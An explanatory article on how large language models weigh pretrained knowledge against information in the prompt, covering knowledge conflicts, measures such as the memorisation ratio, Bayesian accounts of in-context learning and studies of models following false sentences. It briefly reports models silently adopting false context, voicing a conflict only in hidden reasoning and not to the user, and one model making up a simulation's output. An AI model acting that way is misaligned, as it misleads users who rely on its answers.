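# Pretrained knowledge versus new information in the prompt: how large language models balance the two

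## What are the two sources of a language model's knowledge, and how can they conflict?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation, which may be an answer, a summary or a computer program. Its output depends on two sources of information. The first is what the network learned in training, including facts, conventions and ways of phrasing things. The second is the text that the user supplies. Usually the two agree, or one fills gaps in the other. Sometimes they support different answers, and the output then depends on which has more influence.

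Someone who pastes in a contract and asks about the notice period wants the one in that contract, even if most contracts have a different one. An engineer with the manual for a new software release needs the new command, even though the old one appears on thousands of web pages. Questions about today's news depend on facts that did not exist when training ended, and Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) observe in *Task Matters* that prompts often contain information newer than the model's training data. But pasted text can also be wrong, and a model that follows it passes the error on to whoever relies on the answer.

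### How one prediction uses both sources

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. For example, "all" is likely to follow "so long and thanks for", but "of" is not. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes its predictions with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are "weights". Current models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters.

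Pretraining is the first stage of setting the network's parameters. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the parameters come to hold a lot of knowledge about the world, because much text is hard to predict without it. For example, a network cannot reliably continue "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" unless its parameters link the book to Virginia Woolf.

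Post-training is all the training that developers do after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions and commands paired with suitable responses; preference training, which favours the kinds of response that people rate highly; and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to reasoning problems. These stages also change the weights. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the next round of training.

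A prompt is the text that the model receives in use. It often holds more than the user typed: the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents that other software has added. The model's whole job is then to compute

P(next token | prompt; weights)

that is, the probability of each possible next token, given this prompt and these weights. Training fixes the weights and the user varies the prompt, but both enter every prediction.

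When a prompt contains only the question "What is the capital of Poland?", the model must rely on its weights, which make "Warsaw" very probable. If the prompt instead reads "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", the same weights still favour "Warsaw". But they also favour repeating "London" from the prompt, because later sentences in training text often repeat names from earlier ones. Both cities therefore rank near the top of the single list of probabilities that the model calculates. The model emits a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation, so an answer that starts with "London" tends to build on it.

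The example comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, in which Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired countries with wrong capitals in 62,992 such prompts. They point out that the false sentence makes the task ambiguous, because the model could be meant to give the real capital or to go along with the false one. Small changes of wording can change which capital a model favours. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the exercise on 31 models. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, favoured the true capital in none of the cases when the prompt ended in a plain question, and in 95% of them when it ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

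### Parametric and contextual knowledge

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights alone. Contextual knowledge is information supplied in the prompt, such as a document, a rule, a set of examples or a user's statement. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two support different answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gave an early formal statement of the problem. It created conflicts by entity substitution, which replaces the correct name in a passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917.

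"Knowledge" here can be false or outdated. The sentence about London is false but still counts as contextual knowledge, and a fact that went out of date last month remains parametric knowledge until somebody retrains the model.

A model can also adapt to a task from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Much of this material consists of demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their outputs. For instance, a prompt might contain two film reviews with their labels, followed by a third review for the model to label. Jurafsky and Martin explain that only the context and the network's internal activity change. The weights stay the same, and a new conversation without the demonstrations starts from them again.

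Retrieval-augmented generation supplies contextual knowledge automatically. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This lets a company's support assistant quote a manual that was not in the training data. Retrieval makes up for missing and outdated facts in the weights but doesn't change the weights, so Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, regard conflicts as inevitable in such systems.

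### What the model can answer

Asked about Poland after the sentence about London, a model can do one of four things:

- give the memorised answer, Warsaw, which the weights support;
- give the context answer, London, which the prompt supports;
- report both, for example by answering that the text names London but that Poland's capital is Warsaw;
- do neither, by naming some third city, declining to answer or producing something unusable.

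The last outcome is much more common in some models than in others. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had five recent models answer a question and then showed them a sentence that contradicted the answer. Four of the models gave neither answer in 0.7% to 5.9% of cases, while the fifth, DeepSeek V3, did so in 25.5%.

Users would often want a model to report both answers, but studies that record only its final choice don't show whether it did. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that five leading models could answer correctly unaided, added a document arguing for a wrong option, and asked for a choice with a short justification. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the contradiction. When a model chose the document's answer, the researchers called it "silent adoption" if the model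 mentioned no problem and "flagged adoption" if it noted the tension but went along with the document anyway. A tally of final answers would count the two the same, but flagged adoption at least gives the user a reason to check. Three of the five models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning trace, the working text before the answer that chat products often hide, than in the justification shown to the user.

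Whether a model should answer from the context or from memory depends on the task. Sun and colleagues distinguish tasks that require the context answer (such as reporting what a passage states), those that require the memorised answer despite a distracting passage, and those that require both.

### Faithful answers and true answers

Faithfulness is the agreement of an answer with the supplied context, whether or not the context is true. Factual accuracy is the agreement of an answer with the world, whatever the context contains. "London" is a perfectly faithful answer and an inaccurate one. The two standards part company in a way that depends on which of the sources happens to be right:

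| | Memory true | Memory false |
|---|---|---|
| **Context true** | The prompt gives Warsaw and so do the weights. There is no conflict, and the faithful answer is accurate. | The weights hold an outdated or mistaken fact and the prompt corrects it. The faithful answer is accurate; the memorised answer is wrong. |
| **Context false** | The prompt gives London and the weights give Warsaw. The faithful answer is wrong; the memorised answer is accurate. | The prompt gives London and the weights give, say, Kraków. Neither answer is accurate. |

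The football world title is an example of the top right cell. Fouilhé and colleagues note that Argentina were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final, which Spain won. A model trained before that final has learned that Argentina are the champions, but if the prompt reports Spain's victory, the model should follow the prompt.

Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between context and memory to two causes, which match the two cells where exactly one source is right. The first is temporal misalignment, where the world has changed and the context is correct. The second is misinformation, accidental or planted, where the context is wrong. They rightly criticize existing remedies for failing to distinguish the two, since making a model more faithful to the context helps in the World Cup example but does harm in the London one. The contradiction alone doesn't show which cause is present, because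 in both cases the context conflicts with the model's weights. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as a date, a source, or the plausibility of the claim.

### Other conflicts, and how common they are

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts into three types, using the example of which country has won the most World Cups. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a retrieved page names Italy, but the model would answer Brazil without it. In an inter-context conflict, two documents in the prompt contradict each other, with one naming Germany and the other Brazil. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's learned knowledge is inconsistent, so it answers Brazil to one phrasing of the question and Argentina to another.

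From here on, "knowledge conflict" means context-memory conflict, though the other types still affect it. Inconsistent training data are a main source of intra-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that users have less control over this type than over context-memory conflict, which they can steer to some degree by adding context. Intra-memory conflict also makes it harder to say what a model has memorised. If a model answers "Brazil" to one wording of a question and "Argentina" to another, it is unclear which answer the weights support. Sun and colleagues therefore count an answer as parametric knowledge only when the model gives it across several rewordings and rejects the alternative.

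Estimates of how often context and memory conflict in practice vary widely. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared the unaided answers of three older models with the documents belonging to five question sets. The two disagreed for as few as 14% of the questions in one set and as many as 82% in another, a set about news stories. This method counts any disagreement as a conflict, whether the model's answer was a poor guess or a well-learned fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that conflicts are rare in material made up of claims and the evidence retrieved for them, and that artificial test sets exaggerate the effect of conflicts. The rate therefore probably depends heavily on the subject matter and on whether poor guesses count as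 conflicts.

The survey's three types do not distinguish conflicts about facts from conflicts about rules or label mappings. Suppose a prompt contains demonstrations in which every favourable film review has the label "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". This contradicts everything in training about those words, but it is a convention for the task, so it is neither true nor false. The table above therefore does not apply, and all that matters is whether the output follows the convention. A contract can contain both kinds of conflict, because its signing date is a fact, while a clause that counts Saturdays as business days is a rule.

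Success on a task with demonstrations is also weak evidence that the model has learned the rule from them. Jurafsky and Martin report that demonstrations with incorrect answers can still improve performance, apparently because demonstrations mainly help by showing what the task is and what form the output should take.

### Two basic measures

Most experiments on factual conflicts boil down to counting answers. The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the context answer:

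context-following rate = context answers ÷ all conflict cases

The memorisation ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, leaves out every output except the two competing answers:

memorisation ratio = memorised answers ÷ (memorised answers + context answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about Poland, and gives the context answer 60 times, the memorised answer 30 times and something else 10 times. The context-following rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. The memorisation ratio is 30 ÷ 90, or 33%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because the 10 other answers count in the first denominator but not the second. Neither formula has a separate category for an answer that reports both cities, so here it would have to go among the 10.

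Leaving those outputs out can hide how rarely a model gives either answer. A model that gave 6 context answers, 3 memorised answers and 91 refusals would also have a memorisation ratio of 33%, but its context-following rate would be 6%. Real data sets are less extreme. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a study of eight models, excluded about a fifth of its responses because they gave neither answer, leaving 3,805 of 4,799.

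A model can also have a low memorisation ratio because it never learned the fact, rather than because it deferred to the prompt. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes this point about the lowest scores, and Fouilhé and colleagues found clear cases of it. Several of their smaller models could not name the author of a single book in the test set, even with no false statement in the prompt, so their near-zero rates of memorised answers did not show which source they favoured. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. This screens out some failures of comprehension, but to establish that the model could have answered without the passage, the experimenter has to ask the question on its own first.

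## When does pretrained knowledge help a model use a prompt?

A prompt usually leaves out most of what a model needs to answer it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with two short sentences and the start of a third: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) ranked "Polish" as the most probable next word. The prompt includes neither Poland nor an instruction to give a nationality, and "a physicist" would have been just as true. The first two sentences showed that the answer should be a nationality, but the fact about Curie came from the model's weights. Pretrained knowledge did not compete with the prompt here, because the model needed it to complete the third sentence.

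### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie and colleagues trace the ability to use demonstrations in a prompt to the structure of pretraining text. Most documents keep to one subject and one form. A short biography, for instance, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A network predicts the next word better if it can tell from the first few lines that the text is a biography, so pretraining encourages that inference. The researchers call the hidden property that the network infers a "concept". Given a prompt full of demonstrations, the network similarly infers the concept that best accounts for all of them and answers accordingly. On this view, demonstrations pick out a task the model has already learned rather than teach it a new one.

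The prediction is then a weighted average over concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Each demonstration changes the weights, P(concept | prompt), and after enough demonstrations one concept has nearly all the weight. This is Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities using evidence.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model can infer a prompt's task from demonstrations when its training text is of an idealised kind, generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit tokens). Prompts look unlike training documents. A list of demonstrations might put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", for example, which a real biography rarely does. The theorem shows that predictions still approach the best possible as the number of demonstrations grows, provided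 each one carries enough information about the task to outweigh the odd format. It also assumes that the task was among those in the training text. Small networks trained on artificial text of this type learned from demonstrations, and did better with more and longer ones. But as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Experiments are needed to show whether commercial models behave this way.

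### A worked example

With only two candidate rules, the calculation reduces to one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the two rules' probabilities before any demonstrations, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the demonstrations are under one rule than under the other.

Take the film reviews from the previous section, with their labels reversed. Suppose that a model starts by giving the normal labelling rule 95% and the reversed rule 5%, which makes the odds on reversal 1 to 19. Suppose also that each reversed demonstration favours reversal by 4 to 1. (The ratio isn't infinite because real data contain mistakes and ambiguous reviews, so a reversed label is possible under the normal rule too.) Three demonstrations multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The new odds are 64 to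 19, and the probability of reversal is 64 ÷ 83, or about 77%. If the model instead starts out 99.9% sure of the normal rule, it takes five demonstrations to pass one half:

| Reversed demonstrations | Probability of reversal, starting from 5% | Probability of reversal, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 46% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 77% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 20% |
| 5 | 98% | 51% |
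| 6 | 99.5% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the first three demonstrations make reversal sixty times more probable, yet the model would still label the next review normally. Someone who looked only at its answers would conclude that the demonstrations had no effect.

Real models produce curves of roughly this shape. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of a persona it would not normally adopt, such as a psychopath. As the number of answers grew, the probability of the model answering in character rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. A formula built on the odds rule predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98, in a fit that also covered runs where the researchers directly adjusted the network's internal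 activity. They had to modify the rule so that later demonstrations counted for less, whereas the table counts every demonstration equally.

### Do the labels matter?

If demonstrations only identify a familiar task, wrong labels should do limited harm, because the inputs and the list of possible labels are enough to identify it. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six language models, using up to 26 data sets and usually 16 demonstrations. They replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same list. Performance fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases, and by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

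Other changes hurt performance more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that models rely little on which label goes with which text.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed this. They measured the probability that a model gave to the right label as well as its accuracy, which depends only on the model's top answer. If that probability falls from 95% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change. In tests on nine tasks, when a model did better than chance with correctly labeled demonstrations, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right label. The drop grew with the number of demonstrations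 and tended to be larger in bigger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used no more than 16 demonstrations, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models who wrote each one. All but one of the models beat chance, so those models must have learned something about the two writers from the labelled examples in the prompt. The models may well have already had a general notion of writing style, as the researchers acknowledge, but not of these two people's habits.

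### Recognising a task and learning one

Both results make sense if demonstrations work in two ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition, where a model identifies a familiar task and applies what it already knows, from task learning, where it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. They compared three versions of the same demonstrations across 16 classification data sets:

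- correct labels, which allow both;
- random labels, which leave only recognition, because the pairings carry no information;
- arbitrary symbols used consistently, such as 0 for one class and 1 for the other, with no description of the task, which leave only learning.

Recognition appeared even in the smallest models. With eight randomly labelled examples, a GPT-3 version with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance, but larger models and more examples brought little improvement. Learning from arbitrary symbols was weak in small models and improved steadily with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the largest tested model in Meta's OPT family did as well with symbols as with ordinary labels. The gains were smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where models seemed to rely more on prior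 knowledge.

This explains much of the disagreement between the two earlier studies, since Min and colleagues mostly used models and prompts of a size at which recognition dominates. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tested for recognition by checking whether an example such as "Germany" with the label "Berlin" brought up the word "capital" inside the network. Models passed this kind of test on some data sets and failed it on others, so recognition can't be assumed. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities also compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

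Task learning is hard to reconcile with the claim that demonstrations only select a known task, because no training document pairs those inputs with those symbols. One possible reply is that one of the learned concepts is very general, something like "each symbol stands for one kind of text, so work out which". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that task learning may be an advanced form of recognition. The reply is plausible, but it weakens the theory, because if concepts can be that general, almost any successful adaptation counts as selecting one.

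### Coin flips

Coin flips make it easy to calculate how much a model should change its predictions in response to new evidence, which nobody knows exactly for film reviews. One can treat a prior belief as a number of imaginary flips. A belief equivalent to 7 heads and 3 tails gives a 70% chance of heads. After 10 real flips with 2 heads, the predicted chance should be (7 + 2) ÷ (10 + 10), or 45%.

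*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the priors of several small open models, using 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. The researchers then stated a bias in the prompt, for example that the coin lands on heads 20% of the time. This had little effect on models with only pretraining, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned versions matched the stated bias somewhat better, mainly when it was close to 0% or 100%.

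Actual flips in the prompt worked better than the statement. Three flips clearly improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although even 100 did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mostly to poor priors rather than faulty updating. That seems a little generous given their next experiment, in which the coin changed halfway through from 75% heads to 25%. The models' predictions did not match standard Bayesian updating, which counts every flip equally, but they were much closer to a version that discounts older flips. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best-fitting discount factor was 0.88 per flip, so a flip five places before the latest one counted about half as much. For the instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, so the same flip counted only about 2% as much. Discounting older flips this heavily is useful if the coin may have changed, but it loses useful evidence if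 the coin is always the same.

Newer models can properly use a stated prior, but mostly when they reason in writing before answering. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) asked six models to predict the next in a series of noisy numbers, and told them in a sentence where the average was likely to lie. The precision of this description determines how many observed numbers it should count as. If it counts as 4 and puts the average at 510, while two observed numbers average 570, the best prediction is (4 × 510 + 2 × 570) ÷ 6 = 530.

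When the description was worth 36 demonstrations, no model got even a third of that value without reasoning. With reasoning, four of the six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as the exact calculation. When the prompt gave the description a 10% chance of being wrong, these two also relied on it less if the numbers contradicted it, but they barely made that adjustment without reasoning. The finding that models neglect a stated prior therefore still holds for immediate answers, but not for the best models when they can reason first.

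### Where the Bayesian account fits, and where it fails

The account gets the general pattern right. Demonstrations move predictions in the right direction, a strong prior takes more evidence to overturn than a weak one, and behaviour can switch suddenly after a long stretch without visible change. The account is much less reliable at predicting exact amounts.

Models clearly depart from Bayes' rule in how they respond to the order of demonstrations. Multiplying the same likelihood ratios in a different order gives the same result, so order should not matter. But when Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped labels in three different orders, the predictions differed, and the examples nearest the question had the most influence. They also found that adding demonstrations with flipped labels stopped helping before it had fully overcome the model's preference. In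 the table above, by contrast, enough evidence overturns any prior short of certainty.

A subtler test gives the model no new evidence, only examples drawn from its own predictions. A consistent Bayesian's forecast should not drift, on average, as these examples accumulate, a condition called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate this condition, which led the researchers who ran the test to argue that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

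Reasoning also affects how well models use information in the prompt. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins and put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, so models had to identify a protein from experimental results and could not rely on memorised biology. Without reasoning, models ended up giving the right protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian program did. With reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but made up the simulation's output. When it could run code, it matched the ideal as well.

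These successes benefit users but offer little support for Xie and colleagues' theory. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and does the arithmetic is applying a method it learned in training. The theory concerns what happens inside the network when it predicts a single token, and it still fits that process only approximately.

### Contextual recall

In the Marie Curie example, the model had to know a fact and also work out which fact the prompt called for. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, and they call the combination contextual recall. For example, the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," should lead to "Greece". A model might also have stored the Parthenon's date and architectural style, and only the earlier pairs show that the prompt calls for the country.

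The researchers trained a small network on artificial text about 256 invented subjects, each with eight types of attribute. In the training text, the filler words between subject and attribute indicated which type was coming, much as "is in" indicates a place. The network learned the facts well, but it couldn't retrieve them from its weights when a prompt listed subject-attribute pairs without the filler words, and its accuracy was close to zero.

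Further training on bare pairs for half of the subjects fixed this for the other half too. Since the network had not been trained on such pairs for those other subjects, it must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it already stored. Training on pairs with a few filler words between them also worked, even though the test prompts had no filler.

Xie and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, learned from demonstrations after pretraining alone. The difference is probably due to the training text. Each of Xie and colleagues' documents followed one concept throughout, so inferring the concept from earlier lines helped predict later ones. In Vasudeva and colleagues' text, the type of attribute kept changing and the filler words always indicated it, so inferring it from earlier lines didn't help. Ordinary web text presumably contains many lists and tables where such inference does help, which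 would explain how GPT-3 could handle the Curie prompt.

### Filling the gaps in a passage

Ordinary passages also depend on stored knowledge. Suppose a report reads "The delegation landed at Heathrow on Boxing Day and left four days later", and a user asks which country the delegation visited and when it left. To answer the United Kingdom and 30 December, a model has to know that Heathrow is in the United Kingdom and that Boxing Day falls on 26 December, neither of which the report states. If the model took an instruction to use only the passage literally, it couldn't answer the question.

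A model can also fill a gap incorrectly without contradicting the prompt. An article from August 2026 might mention "the reigning world champions" in football without naming them. A model trained before that summer's final would fill in Argentina instead of Spain. Comparing the model's answer with the article would not reveal the mistake.

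## When a passage contradicts a known fact, which one does the model follow?

Two influential studies reached opposite conclusions. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often ignored the passage and gave the answer they had memorised. In 2023, Jian Xie, Kai Zhang and colleagues found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that ChatGPT and seven other models usually followed a passage that contradicted their own answers. The studies used differently written passages and tested very different models, and either difference could help explain the conflicting results.

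### How the two studies created conflicts

Longpre and colleagues trained Google's T5 model to answer questions that people had typed into a search engine. During training, a retrieval program supplied one passage per question, which did not always contain the answer. The researchers then tested the model on passages that did contain it, after altering them by entity substitution. On most test sets the model gave the swapped-in answer no more than about half the time. It returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers came from neither source. Given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", for example, the model answered "the oiled bird". (The name means "the crazy chicken".)

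The memorisation ratio was much higher when the answer had appeared in the training set. It was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers.

Jian Xie and colleagues first asked each model questions without a passage and had it write background supporting its answers. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer to each question. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cited a government website and mentioned a royal palace. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background. Finally, the model chose between its memorised answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

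Most of the questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on people, places and creative works. When two passages contradicted ChatGPT's answer, its memorisation ratio was 3.7%. It almost never chose "uncertain", so it followed the passages in about 96% of cases. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9%, and the other six models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%.

The 96% figure includes cases where ChatGPT's original answer was wrong, so it does not measure how often the model abandoned well-learned facts. The study deliberately kept such cases, and before any filtering, 44% of ChatGPT's unaided PopQA answers were wrong. For instance, ChatGPT had named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the "contradicting" passage named the right one.

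### Does coherence explain the difference?

Jian Xie and colleagues thought so. For comparison, they also tried entity substitution on the same models and questions, and the models mostly kept their memorised answers. One edited passage replaced Washington, D.C. with London as the American capital but still listed the Washington Monument among the city's sights, which pointed to the original answer. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C.

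Jeripity Venkata builds this explanation into a theory of three situations, or "regimes". According to the theory, if a model is given only a contradicting passage, the passage's coherence matters most. If the model's own answer is also under consideration, how well the model has learned the fact matters most. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction matters most. The paper contrasts the 96% figure with a 47% rate of reliance on memory "across seven models", which it attributes to Longpre and colleagues. Their paper contains no such overall figure, and their ratios vary far too much with the test set for one number to represent them.

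The 2026 study tested the theory on 450 PopQA questions, making 9,970 calls in all to five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the simplest condition, the prompt contained one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, followed by the question. Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 gave it 98.4% of the time.

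The coherence explanation doesn't easily account for this result. A bare sentence has no supporting detail, source or argument, yet it worked at least as well as the fluent passages of 2023, so current chat models evidently don't need a persuasive passage. But a bare sentence also lacks leftover clues to the original answer, such as the Washington Monument, so those clues may still matter. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the experiment did not compare coherent passages with incoherent ones.

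The age and training of the 2021 models offer a rival explanation, and the original paper has good evidence for it. Longpre and colleagues made all their altered passages in the same way, yet reliance on memory nearly vanished when the questions were unfamiliar. It was also minimal when they trained T5 only on passages that contained the answer, and it rose when retrieval during training was worse. A model trained on many useless passages is likely to learn to ignore them. T5's training data also included many of the test questions.

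Both explanations are probably partly right. Training explains much of the 2021 models' tendency to favor pretrained knowledge over the passage, because the ratio changed so much while the editing method stayed the same. But it cannot explain why the same models in the 2023 study responded differently to edited and fluent passages. A proper test would give current models the same facts in edited, fluent and one-sentence form.

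Fouilhé and colleagues ran part of that test on 31 open models, comparing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage produced more context answers in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B went from 48% to 94%. But a longer passage also tends to repeat its claim, and repetition alone has a strong effect. When the researchers gave the single sentence twice, all seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, favoured the false answer in 85% to 97% of cases. The benefit of a fluent passage may therefore owe as much to repetition as to coherence.

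### When the model has already answered

In another condition, Jeripity Venkata had each model answer the question first, kept that answer in the conversation, and presented the false sentence in a second turn. The share of answers that followed the false sentence fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The table gives the results for all five models, with the second-turn results split by how famous the subject was. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 questions, in which the models were prompted to answer from their own knowledge.

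| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

A reminder in the same message, such as "You said X", had much less effect on some models. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata infers that a model must have given the answer itself in an earlier turn before its knowledge really competes with the false sentence. But the second turn also opened with "New source disagrees", which the single-message version did not include. With that warning of a conflict in only one version, the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect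 of having already answered.

Overall, DeepSeek followed the false sentence only 53% of the time in the second turn, but it also kept its own answer only about 21% of the time, which gives a memorisation ratio of roughly 28%. The remaining responses gave neither answer.

A second passage can have a similar effect to an earlier answer. When Jian Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its memorised answer and one against, its memorisation ratio rose from 8.9% to 65.4%. Even with two passages against and one in favour, the ratio was 50.3%. This is partly a conflict between passages, but GPT-4 favoured the one that matched its memory.

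Length also mattered more for the contradicting passage than for the supporting one. ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time when both answers came with a full passage, but only 18.8% when the researchers cut the contradicting passage to a bare answer. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. So a bare claim can change the model's answer when nothing in the prompt opposes it, but may seldom do so against a full passage that agrees with the model's memory.

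Some models were also very sensitive to the order of the passages. For Llama 2 7B, the memorisation ratio was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

### Well-known facts are harder to override

The table shows that models are less likely to follow a false sentence about a famous subject than about an obscure one, at least after they have given their own answer. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by monthly Wikipedia page views, which ranged from 27 to 373 in the obscure group and from about 2,900 to 492,000 in the famous one. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. The effect was clear in four of the five models, but in Gemini it disappeared under some ways of counting answers that matched neither source.

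Fame only roughly predicts which facts a model has learned. With no passage, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek only 40%, so many of the "conflicts" involved facts the model had not learned properly. When the prompt included a reminder of Llama's own answer, Llama followed the false sentence in 83% of cases where that answer was wrong and 57% where it was right. With the same kind of reminder, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 98% of cases whether its own answer was right or wrong, so gaps in its knowledge had little to do with how often it did so.

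How often people had edited a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, made no difference once the analysis accounted for page views. These questions are mostly about stable facts, such as who wrote a book, and facts that have actually changed may behave differently.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the same idea with capital cities, measuring how often each country's name appears in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was clearly more frequent for countries with more common names. The largest Pythia model gave the memorised capital 11% of the time for the tenth of countries with the rarest names and 75% for the tenth with the most common. Several Qwen3 models, including the two largest, did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest either that these models trained on so much text that they learned even rare facts well, or that the study's word counts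 don't match the models' training data.

Some of these exceptions may have occurred because the model gave the memorised answer too rarely for a pattern to show. With this question wording, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in under 3% of cases for every group of countries. Low rates cannot explain all of the exceptions, however, because the version of Qwen3-14B without post-training gave the memorised capital about a quarter of the time for both rare and common countries.

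In the 2021 experiments, T5 was also more likely to follow the passage when the false answer was a famous person's name rather than an obscure one. This effect appeared only on questions close to T5's training data.

### The task and the instructions

The last column of the table shows a much larger effect than the others. Jeripity Venkata gave the models the same 100 questions and false sentences with two different instructions. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always followed this second instruction. Llama and DeepSeek often still gave the false answer, especially for obscure subjects.

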